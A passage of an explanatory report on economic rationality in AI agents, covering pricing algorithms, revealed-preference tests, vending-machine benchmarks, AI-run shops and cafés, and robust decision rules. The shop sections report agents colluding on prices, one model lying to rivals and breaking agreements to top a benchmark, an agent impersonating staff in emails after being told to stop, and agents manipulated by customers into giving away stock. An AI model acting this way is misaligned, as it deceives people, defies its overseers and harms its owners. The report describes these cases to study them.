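Taking the first acceptable proposal can be sensible if waiting has drawbacks, as in Simon's satisficing. But suppose the customer loses nothing by waiting, and the value of each proposal to the customer is uniform between 0 and 100. The first is worth 50 on average and the best of three is worth 75, so an agent that always takes the first gives up 25 on average. The loss could grow as businesses adapt. Once they learn that speed wins customers, it is rational for each of them to spend money on faster replies and do less to improve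 its offers, and the average proposal may fall below 50.

The agents in the pricing experiments served their owners well at other people's expense, but here the customers' agents served their customers badly, and the fast businesses gained.

### How realistic the simulations are

The pricing simulations leave out much of a real market. Calvano and colleagues' main experiments used two identical firms running the same algorithm under stable demand. Real sellers differ in costs, data and software, and new competitors arrive. A manager would also probably intervene long before a program had finished hundreds of thousands of trial rounds. Firms can train programs in a simulator first, but simulated rivals may behave differently from real ones. Language models avoid the problem of slow learning, but their sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say what a typical firm's agent would do. Their training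 data may also include discussions of textbook pricing games.

The synthetic customers in *Magentic Marketplace* can't complain, tell their agent to wait for more offers or switch to another agent. Model developers could also reduce the preference for first proposals by training their models differently, so the size of that preference in the study may be a poor guide to its size in later agents.

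Field data avoid some of these problems. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This fits the simulations. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in the stations' pricing, and they couldn't tell whether it had learned to avoid undercutting or had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

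## Language-model agents in tests, simulations and real shops

Pricing software only sets prices, but a shop manager also has to pick the stock, deal with suppliers, schedule staff and answer customers, for months on end. Language models can attempt all of these jobs because they take instructions in plain English and can use tools such as email and web search. Researchers have tested them in budgeting exercises, simulated businesses and real shops with real money.

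### Consistency under a budget

A revealed-preference test checks whether an agent's choices are coherent without needing to know what the agent wants. The agent gets a budget and a list of prices and chooses a bundle of goods. The prices change and it chooses again. If it picks one bundle when it could have afforded another, it has revealed a preference for the first.

Let $x_t$ be the bundle the agent chose at prices $p_t$. This bundle is directly revealed preferred to another chosen bundle $x_s$ if $p_t\cdot x_s\le p_t\cdot x_t$, and revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons leads from the first to the second. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) says that whenever $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$,

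$$p_s\cdot x_t\;\ge\;p_s\cdot x_s$$

Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if an agent's choices reveal that it prefers one bundle to another, the preferred bundle must not have been strictly cheaper when the agent chose the other one. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, is that an agent's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that rises with every good explains them all.

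Suppose an ordering agent has 12 to spend on juice and water. In the first week, juice costs 1 and water costs 2, and the agent buys 2 juices and 5 waters. In the second week, the prices swap, and it buys 5 juices and 2 waters. Each week, the other week's order would have cost only 9. The agent has revealed a preference for each order over the other, so no such utility function fits.

The usual score for such failures is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Here they disappear once the budget of 12 shrinks below 9, so the score is 9/12, or 0.75, and the agent wasted up to a quarter of its money.

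Chen and colleagues ran this test on an early GPT model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), with 25 decisions in each area of choice. They found that the model's choices were largely consistent with utility maximisation, but that its scores depended on the wording of the choices.

This sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem than one might infer from a slightly lower score. An agent could spend its whole budget on juice under one wording and on water under another. It would pass GARP under each wording, but the contradiction would appear only if researchers pooled the two sets of choices. The pooled choices are the relevant ones because a manager receives information in many wordings, from supplier emails to complaints.

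*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using GARP and the CCEI, along with a similar test for probabilities, to evaluate models without labelled answers. It also points out that an agent can violate GARP and still score a perfect 1 on the CCEI. This happens when the contradiction depends on two bundles costing exactly the same, because the slightest reduction in the budget removes it.

A good score in one kind of task may not carry over to another, even for people. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) examines this by comparing people's decisions in experiments with supermarket scanner data. A perfect score also doesn't show that an agent's choices are good, since an agent that spent its whole budget on water every week would score 1 even if no customer ever bought water. Judging the choices requires measuring their results. Qian and He's rational value risk does this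 for single answers, and for a shop the obvious result to measure is money.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, wrote it to measure what they call long-term coherence, which means keeping up a task over a long time. This has little to do with GARP. Each step in running the machine is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorates over long runs. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has since given agents real businesses to run.

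Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version of the benchmark, in which the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and has no upper limit.

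Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. This figure is a calculation, and a real person who ran the machine for a year of simulated emails might make much less. Epoch AI notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that amount. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism.

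In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned they were competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is 18% of the $63,000, but the comparison understates the model's performance because competition lowers what any one machine can earn.

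*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 5, which came first, lied to suppliers and agreed to minimum prices while secretly lowering its own. It broke 11 agreements, more than any other agent. The agents in this simulation made explicit agreements, whereas those in earlier pricing experiments kept prices high without communicating.

This may well be rational by the benchmark's objective. A false promise is an easy way to keep a rival's price high while undercutting it. The tactic should stop working once rivals learn not to believe the promises, but a simulated year may end before then. The final balance also leaves out fines for price-fixing and damage to the owner's reputation. An agent can rank first by doing things its owner would never have approved, like the models that exploit their scoring on programming tasks.

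Many similar benchmarks now exist. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a supermarket and a cross-border shop, and observes that final results alone show little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of the newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. This matters for measuring rationality because two agents can both end the year with $5,000, one after ordering the wrong stock all year and the other after running the machine well until a supplier cheated it.

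### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Andon Labs also installed real machines in the offices of AI companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, six models and over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 a machine.

The best-documented real shop run by a language-model agent is Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge, and talked to customers over Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent had to keep notes.

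The shop lost money. Anthropic credits the agent with finding suppliers for unusual requests and refusing to sell harmful items, but lists many mistakes:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.
- For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
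- It charged $3 for a cola that employees could take for free from the fridge next to it, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers.

In the example shop, giving 99% of customers a 25% discount would lower the average price from 5 to about 3.76. If the order stayed at 60 units, daily profit would fall from 90 to 38.

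When an employee questioned the discount, the agent called this an excellent point and said it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. In this report's terms, the agent's objective may have included pleasing the customer as well as making a profit. A discount only moves money from the shop to the customer, so an agent that valued the customer's money as much as the shop's would have no reason to refuse one. But no fixed weighting of the customer's money against the shop's explains why the agent said it would end discounts and then brought them back; it seems to have agreed with whoever had written to it most recently.

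At the end of March 2025, the agent also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, claimed to have signed a contract in person, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how it ended.

### The same shop with better tools

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item. It also got a web browser, software for keeping track of customers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before placing an order. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

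Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with the name Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

| Measure | After the chief executive arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds and store credits give up the whole sale, while a discount gives up only part of it, so moving from discounts to refunds and credits may have left the shop worse off. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses, much like the two networks in Double DQN.

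The business improved and expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most useful changes. This fits the failures of phase one, when the agent could look up a price before quoting it but often didn't.

However, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents over the same period, and describes the boundary between the phases as blurred. The customers, who were staff, had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Nobody can tell from this record how much of the improvement came from better models.

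The agents were still easy to fool. One employee claimed that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this without evidence, then announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive, and people had to step in. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids this.

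Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested the agents harder. According to Futurism, the agent running their machine started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish as it went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a description of the reporters "systematically" manipulating the agent into giving away its whole inventory.

An agent that handles almost every request sensibly can still fail in this way. If it refuses 99% of bad deals and customers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Customers who discover a trick will also repeat it and tell their colleagues. An agent's average quality on honest requests is therefore a poor guide to its losses once people look for its worst response.

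### A boutique in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna ran on Claude. The founders wanted to find out what it could and couldn't handle, not to profit from retail.

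Luna found contractors, had the shop painted, designed a logo, and interviewed and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped with the lease and permits. It also reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend but got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. Later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put them on sale in the shop.

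The choice of stock was also odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which carries the Times report, describes many candles, empty front windows and no price tags. Customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna for prices.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg.

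If that figure means sales, it looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and employees earn $22 to $24 an hour, so one person working eight hours costs about $184. If goods cost 40% of their selling price, as in the example shop, $500 of sales leaves $300 after paying for the stock, but rent and one employee cost $434. The shop would need about $720 in sales a day to break even, before electricity, taxes and the cost of running the model.

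Sales seem to have fallen well short of either figure. In September, a reporter for SFGate found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter wrote, in an article quoted on Slashdot, that $60,000 of the budget remained and that revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI.

The fall was $40,000 in five months, and the rent for those months comes to $37,500. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, nearly all of the fall could be due to the lease, which the founders chose. Even the best policy might have lost money in the first five months with this lease. Luna is responsible only for the part of the loss that a better choice of stock, prices and opening hours would have avoided, and nobody has estimated how large that part is.

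A clearer failure came in August. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The dismissal was easy to justify, but Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written, and someone had to remind it.

Staff made up for some of Luna's mistakes. When employees ignore a manager's worst instructions, the manager looks better than its decisions warrant. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and an AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to remove it. Staff sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back because they didn't want to leave the shop unattended.

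*On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, mentions broken tools, suppliers who stopped replying and cost data that conflicted with Luna's intended prices. A language model's account of its own difficulties isn't strong evidence, but tools and data were also the main things Anthropic had to fix in its office shop.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, where an agent called Mona was the manager and people made the coffee. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), who quotes Andon Labs' account, adds that the baristas displayed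 such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that by June a starting stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 kronor, a loss of 94%. That count begins on 15 March, about a month before the café opened, so the loss combines setup costs with the cost of running the café badly.

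By then Andon Labs had switched Mona to GPT-5.5 to compare the two models as managers. A barista found the new version more of a micromanager. It asked for stock counts down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell a table cinnamon buns, but on the day of the visit it hadn't ordered any buns. It had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to let in the driver, who had no key.

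Some problems involved deception rather than incompetence. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After someone told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. This may have been an effective way to get a licence, so it might have raised a score based on profit.

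The café was still losing money in the autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Russell and Subramanian's point about computation applies here, because a manager whose computation costs more than the shop's revenue would do better to compute less, however good its decisions are. Whether it is worth checking every box of stock may depend on how busy the café is.

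Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) gives one reason for the poor sales. During the summer, the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering all fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that stays good at room temperature. At lunchtime, office workers and families came in, asked for food and left.

In the example shop, ordering 0 is the only way to be certain of wasting nothing, but it also earns nothing. Waste is a cost worth reducing, but a shop that aimed only to minimize it would stock nothing.

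Once a café stops selling pastries, it has no new sales data to show demand for them, so an agent that looks only at sales records will find no reason to order them again. The example shopkeeper who mistakes sales for demand makes the same error in a milder form. At the café, the baristas knew how many people were leaving hungry. Kenh14 says that the wall phone for sending feedback to Mona only repeated the opening hours.

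### Causes of the failures

Under Hullman and colleagues' rule for experiments on people, a decision-maker is at fault only for losses it had enough information to avoid. That rule is more useful here than the most common explanation for these stories, that the agents aren't intelligent enough yet, which is too vague to test.

| Likely main cause | Cases | Did the agent have enough information? |
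|---|---|---|
| Losing track of its own plans | No staff on opening day, the event for 150 people, the lateness policy | Yes, it had made the plans itself |
| Agreeableness | The 25% discount, refunds on request | Yes |
| Manipulation by customers | The false vote, the reporters' free goods | It had reason to ask for proof |
| Missing information | The price paid for stock, the driver without a key | Not always, but it could have asked |
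| Too narrow a target | No fresh food in the café | Only if someone told it about lost customers |
| Costs that others chose | The lease in San Francisco | Knowing about them would not have helped |

Agreeableness and manipulation are easy to confuse because both lead to giveaways, but they need different remedies. An agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks needs a firmer objective, while one that believes in an invented vote needs to check claims. A stricter objective alone wouldn't have protected Claudius from the vote, because an agent trying to maximize profit would also obey a new chief executive if it thought the appointment was real.

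Memory failures look like the most persistent problem. They appear in the simulation, the office shop, San Francisco and Stockholm, with models from more than one company. They also undermine the expected-utility picture at an early point, because every formula for an agent that acts over time assumes that the agent chooses based on its current state. A shop's state includes the orders and promises it has already made. If the agent's notes omit the delivery it booked yesterday, it may respond perfectly well to the situation in its notes, but that isn't the shop's actual situation.

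In some cases, outsiders can't determine the cause. The agent may have ordered the eggs because it lacked information about the kitchen or because it failed to use information it had. Andon Labs could often tell which, because it has records of what the agents had read before each decision. It could also give the same record to another model or a person and see what they would have ordered.

### What a fair comparison would need

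These businesses show what kinds of mistakes agents make, but we can't tell from them how much worse an agent is than a human manager, because no human ran the same shop under the same conditions. Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, which is plausible because Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 item. It is much less clear that the boutique's agent did worse than a human would, since many human owners also fail to cover the rent on a new shop.

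The companies that run the experiments also have a stake in the results. Anthropic makes the model used in its office shop. Andon Labs built the benchmark, ran the shops and, in September 2026, released Pion, a platform for letting agents run whole companies. Both have published many embarrassing failures, which counts in their favour, but memorable failures also attract publicity, while routine successes go unreported.

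A fair test of decision-making would give a human manager the same premises, budget and employees. The human would also have to work remotely, through the same messages and photos, because much of what Luna and Mona missed is obvious to anyone standing in the room. A test meant to help decide whether to hire a human or an AI should compare the value of the whole arrangement, with the human working in the shop as usual and both the human's wages and the AI's running cost counted.

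A shop's accounts need to include the cost of human help, because an owner has to pay for the time people spend helping the agent. In Project Vend's second phase, a person still checked every purchase before it went ahead. People also sorted out the false election and Andon Market's permits.

The experimenters would also have to use the same model throughout the test, or switch between models on a schedule set in advance. Gemini ran the café for its opening weeks, when curiosity presumably brought people in, and OpenAI's models ran it in the months after that. A direct comparison of sales would therefore give Gemini an unfair advantage. The experimenters should also record set-up costs separately, since these would distort the comparison too.

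Chance also makes managers hard to compare. In the example shop, daily profit has a standard deviation of about 100. Suppose one manager earns 20 a day more than another on average, and they run separate but identical shops. Each needs about 200 independent days before the true gap is even twice the standard error of the measured gap. Real shops are never identical, and their days aren't independent, since a street closure or a bad review affects weeks of trade. Randomly assigning several shops to each kind of manager would deal with this, but each shop would cost $7,500 a month in rent if rents were similar to Andon Market's.

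Simulations are far cheaper to repeat. Vending-Bench 2 already runs each model five times, while none of these shops has been run more than once. An affordable design might use simulations to compare managers and real shops to find what the simulations leave out. Customers would need to be handled similarly in both. Part of the test should use ordinary customers who don't know that an AI is in charge, and part should pay people to try to cheat the manager, whether human or AI. The two parts should be scored separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many cheats the experimenters had invited.

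## Decision rules that allow for wrong assumptions

Designers usually can't tell in advance which of their assumptions will fail. Some decision rules therefore give a lower expected value if the model is right but a smaller loss if it is wrong.

### Scarf's rule

In 1958, Herbert Scarf worked out how much a shop should stock if the owner knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Many distributions share those two numbers. Scarf's rule picks the order that earns the most under whichever of them is worst for that order. If a unit costs $c$ and sells for $p$, and demand has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the order is

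$$q=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

unless even this order could lose money on average, in which case the shop should stock nothing. The formula follows from a bound on missed sales that *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) sets out.

In the example shop, demand has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28.9, so the rule gives an order of 55.9. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) notes that the worst distribution, the one that gives the lowest earnings for that mean and standard deviation, has only two possible values. Here they are 26.4 units on 60% of days and 85.4 units on the rest, and the shop would earn 79.3 a day on average. If demand is uniform, the shop earns 89.6, compared with 90 for the best order.

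This protection costs little but has little benefit. An order of 60 would earn at least 78.6 under any of the same distributions, because knowing the mean and standard deviation already rules out the most damaging mistakes.

When the nearby factory closes and demand halves, Scarf's order earns only 13.2 a day. Mean demand is now 25, so the new distribution is outside the set of distributions the rule covers. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) extends the rule to an owner who knows only a range for the mean and an upper limit on the variance. The worst case then combines the lowest mean with the highest variance.

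| What the owner assumes | Order | Daily profit, original demand | Daily profit, halved demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is uniform between 0 and 100 | 60 | 90 | 5 |
| Mean 50, standard deviation 28.9 | 55.9 | 89.6 | 13.2 |
| Mean between 25 and 50, standard deviation at most 28.9 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 45.0 |

The last order costs the shop 21 each day the factory stays open. It does better on average than ordering 60 only if the chance of closure is above about 35%. The worst-case rule doesn't use that probability. This is an advantage when nobody knows it, but it also means that a carelessly chosen set can cost more than the danger it guards against.

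### Worst cases over time

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, applied worst-case choice to agents that act repeatedly. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of plausible transition probabilities for each state and action, called an uncertainty set, in place of a single estimate. Bellman's equation gains a minimum:

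$$V(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\right]$$

The agent picks the action that does best if the world responds in the worst way the set allows. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that solving the worst-case equation takes hardly more computation than solving the original, if KL divergence defines the sets.

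*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes one way to choose a set, which is to put an interval around each observed frequency and make it wider where there are fewer observations. Suppose the shop has stocked one unit of a new item on each of 25 days, at the usual prices, and sold it on about half of them. At that rate, stocking the item earns 0.5 a day on average. But a 95% interval for the chance of a sale runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, and at 0.3 the item loses 0.5 a day, so a robust shopkeeper drops it. Ruling out a loss would take nearly 100 days of sales data, which the shop can't collect once it stops stocking the item.

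The equation also makes sets larger than the evidence requires. It needs the sets to be rectangular, which means that the worst case for one state and action doesn't restrict the worst case for any other. Without rectangularity, even calculating how badly a given policy could do may be computationally intractable. An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the problem this requirement can cause. Every other day, a shop orders from one of two suppliers. One always sends good stock, worth 1 when it arrives the next day, and the other always sends worthless stock, but the shopkeeper doesn't know which is which.

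| What the shopkeeper guards against | Highest value the shopkeeper can guarantee ($\gamma=0.9$) |
|---|---|
| One supplier is always good and the other always bad | 4.29 |
| The first is good with any probability $p$, and the second with probability $1-p$ | 2.37 |
| Each may be good or bad, whatever the other is like | 0 |

In the first row, the shopkeeper picks a supplier at random and learns from the first delivery which one to use. In the second, $p$ might be one half, in which case there is nothing to learn. In the third row, the fully rectangular version, both suppliers might be bad, so a robust shopkeeper would never order if ordering cost anything.

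Nilim and El Ghaoui make a related complaint that using a separate interval for each probability can produce very conservative policies. Sets that link the actions available in a state, as in the second row, are less extreme. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that these sets typically lead to better policies when they are built from data.

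*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) tested worst-case planning in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross an icy grid without falling into a hole and may slip on any move. Both planners in the table simulated many possible futures and assumed a 30% chance of slipping. The robust planner also allowed for error in that figure, using a Wasserstein distance to define the set of alternatives it considered.

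| Actual chance of slipping | Success, standard planner | Success, robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 58% |
| 30% | 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 7% | 20% |

The robust planner does better even in the middle row, where the assumed chance is correct. No policy can beat the one that is optimal for a correct assumption, so the standard planner can't have found that policy. Some of the robust planner's advantage must therefore come from something other than protection against a wrong model, perhaps from searching better with a limited number of simulations. Dam and colleagues describe their formulation as overly conservative.

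### Pessimism about untried actions

An agent that learns from a fixed set of records, such as the sepsis system, can't check what would have happened under actions that nobody took. Since its estimates for those actions can be far too high, most methods for this setting, known as offline reinforcement learning, discourage them. A common rule replaces the estimated reward $\hat r(s,a)$ with

$$\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,U(s,a)$$

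where $U$ measures how much several models trained on the same records disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, explain that such methods approximate a worst-case choice over all the models that fit the data.

They illustrate the drawback with two options. In the records, one succeeds half the time and the other never appears. Their models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried option, so an agent with a large enough penalty for such differences always chose the familiar one, however good the other was.

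Suppose the agent has 100 turns, and the untried option's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that tries it ten times and keeps it if it succeeds more than five times can expect about 60 successes, while the pessimist can expect 50. If the option never succeeds, the agent loses about five successes by trying it. The café that stopped ordering pastries was in the pessimist's position, and trying ten trays of buns would have cost it little.

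Ni and colleagues built a practical alternative that trains an agent to do well on average across the plausible models and to adapt as it learns which one is right. On 33 standard datasets, the method was about as good overall as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. However, the agent needs a chance to experiment after deployment. Pessimism is therefore easier to defend in a hospital, where an unfamiliar dose could harm a patient, than in a shop, where a failed experiment might waste a tray of buns.

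### Training across many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation also optimises an average. Developers vary simulator settings such as friction, lighting or demand during training, hoping that the real world will resemble one of the variations. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block. On the real hand, the trained system managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with 0 for one trained without randomisation. Qian and colleagues also found that randomisation reduced the rational risk gap in their toy environments.

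If half of the simulated shops have the original demand and half have the halved demand, the best single order is 40. It earns 80 a day in the original shop and 40 in the halved one. Averaged over both, it earns more than an order of 60, but in each shop it earns less than a program designed for that shop would. The developer's choice of settings therefore works as a prior, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one. If demand falls to between 0 and 25, which no simulation included, the same order loses 17.5 a day.

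Some developers let a second learner choose disturbances to make the agent fail. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), agents trained this way behave more cautiously, and simulated walkers keep their centre of gravity lower. The method doesn't require developers to specify an uncertainty set, but it offers no formal guarantee of robustness.

### Working out what has changed

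A program with a memory can change its order over time, because each day's demand is evidence about whether the factory has closed. Suppose it starts with a 1% belief that the factory has closed and sees the full demand every day. Demand below 50 is twice as likely if the factory has closed, so each such day doubles the odds of closure. After ten such days in a row, the belief is 91%. The best order is $60/(1+b)$ when the belief $b$ is at least 20%, so it is now 31.4. A program that only adds new days to its old records would barely have reduced its order by then.

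Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, develop this idea for agents that act over time. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent sees only part of the state. Theirs includes a causal model, and they represent each possible shift $\sigma$ as a change to particular parts of it. The agent keeps a joint belief about the state and the shift. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

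$$b'(s',\sigma)\;\propto\;P(o\mid s')\sum_s b(s,\sigma)\,P(s'\mid s,a;\sigma)$$

It can then choose actions partly for what they would reveal about the shift.

The paper's main theorem is that this extra uncertainty preserves the structure that standard POMDP algorithms rely on. The expected value of any fixed plan of finite length is an average over the possible states and shifts, weighted by the beliefs. The value of the best plan is the highest of these averages, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined in a convex shape. But the number of pieces can grow very quickly, and the paper has no experiments to show how large a problem the method can handle.

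The method can also settle on the wrong shift. If demand falls to between 0 and 25 and the program considers only the original and halved levels, it becomes certain of the halved level and orders 30. It then earns 2.5 a day, whereas ordering 15 would earn 22.5. Even a complete list of shifts may not be enough. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, someone tampers with a fair coin so that it shows heads three-quarters of the time. The change might turn half of all tails into heads, or turn every tail into heads and half of all heads into tails. The agent can't distinguish these from the new frequency alone, but with a coin that always landed heads, the first would change nothing and the second would produce tails half the time.

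### Passing hard cases to a person

An agent that can't resolve its uncertainty may be able to ask someone else to decide, but it needs a reliable signal of when it can't decide well on its own. A model's stated confidence is often unreliable. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, is a way to calibrate it.

The developer sets aside $n$ cases with known answers and scores each one by how implausible the model finds the true answer. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$, the developer takes the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, in order from lowest to highest. For a new case, the system lists every answer that scores no higher. This list, $C(X)$, satisfies

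$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

however bad the model is, provided that the new case and the earlier ones are exchangeable, as independent draws from one distribution are. A bad model simply produces long lists. The system can then act when the list has one answer and pass the case to a person when it has more.

The guarantee covers all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases where the system acts by itself. Suppose a diagnostic system with a 90% guarantee handles 1,000 patients. For 800 of them, it lists only one answer, either "sepsis" or "no sepsis", and acts on it. The other 200 lists contain both answers and can't be wrong. All 100 permitted errors could therefore fall among the 800, an error rate of 12.5%.

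A distribution shift weakens the guarantee further. If $d$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, the guarantee falls to $1-\alpha-d$. With 99 days of records, the shop's 90% upper limit on demand is the 90th smallest daily demand, or about 90 units. If demand doubles, that limit covers only 45% of days. If demand halves, the limit is nearly twice the highest demand, but a coverage check won't reveal the problem because the limit covers every day. A shift can also leave the lists short but missing the right answer. When a new strain of flu rarely causes fever, a model trained on the old strain may list only "no flu" for an infected patient, and no one will be asked to review the case.

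Having an AI hand uncertain cases to people can improve outcomes, even when a simple confidence threshold determines which cases it hands over. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, simulated clinicians looking for cancer in medical images with the help of a slightly more accurate AI. When the AI made every decision, outcomes improved by an average of 0.041 on the paper's utility scale. When it decided only the roughly 65% of cases in which it was confident, and clinicians decided the rest, the gain was 0.078. The larger gain depends on the AI and the clinicians tending to make mistakes on different cases. If they find the same cases hard, handing those cases to clinicians adds little. Real clinicians may also do worse than the simulated ones when every case they see is hard.

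### Whether to use the system at all

Lehner and Yeo focus mainly on a loss that accuracy figures don't measure. An AI can reduce total errors while causing some that a person would not have made, and people may judge those errors more harshly.

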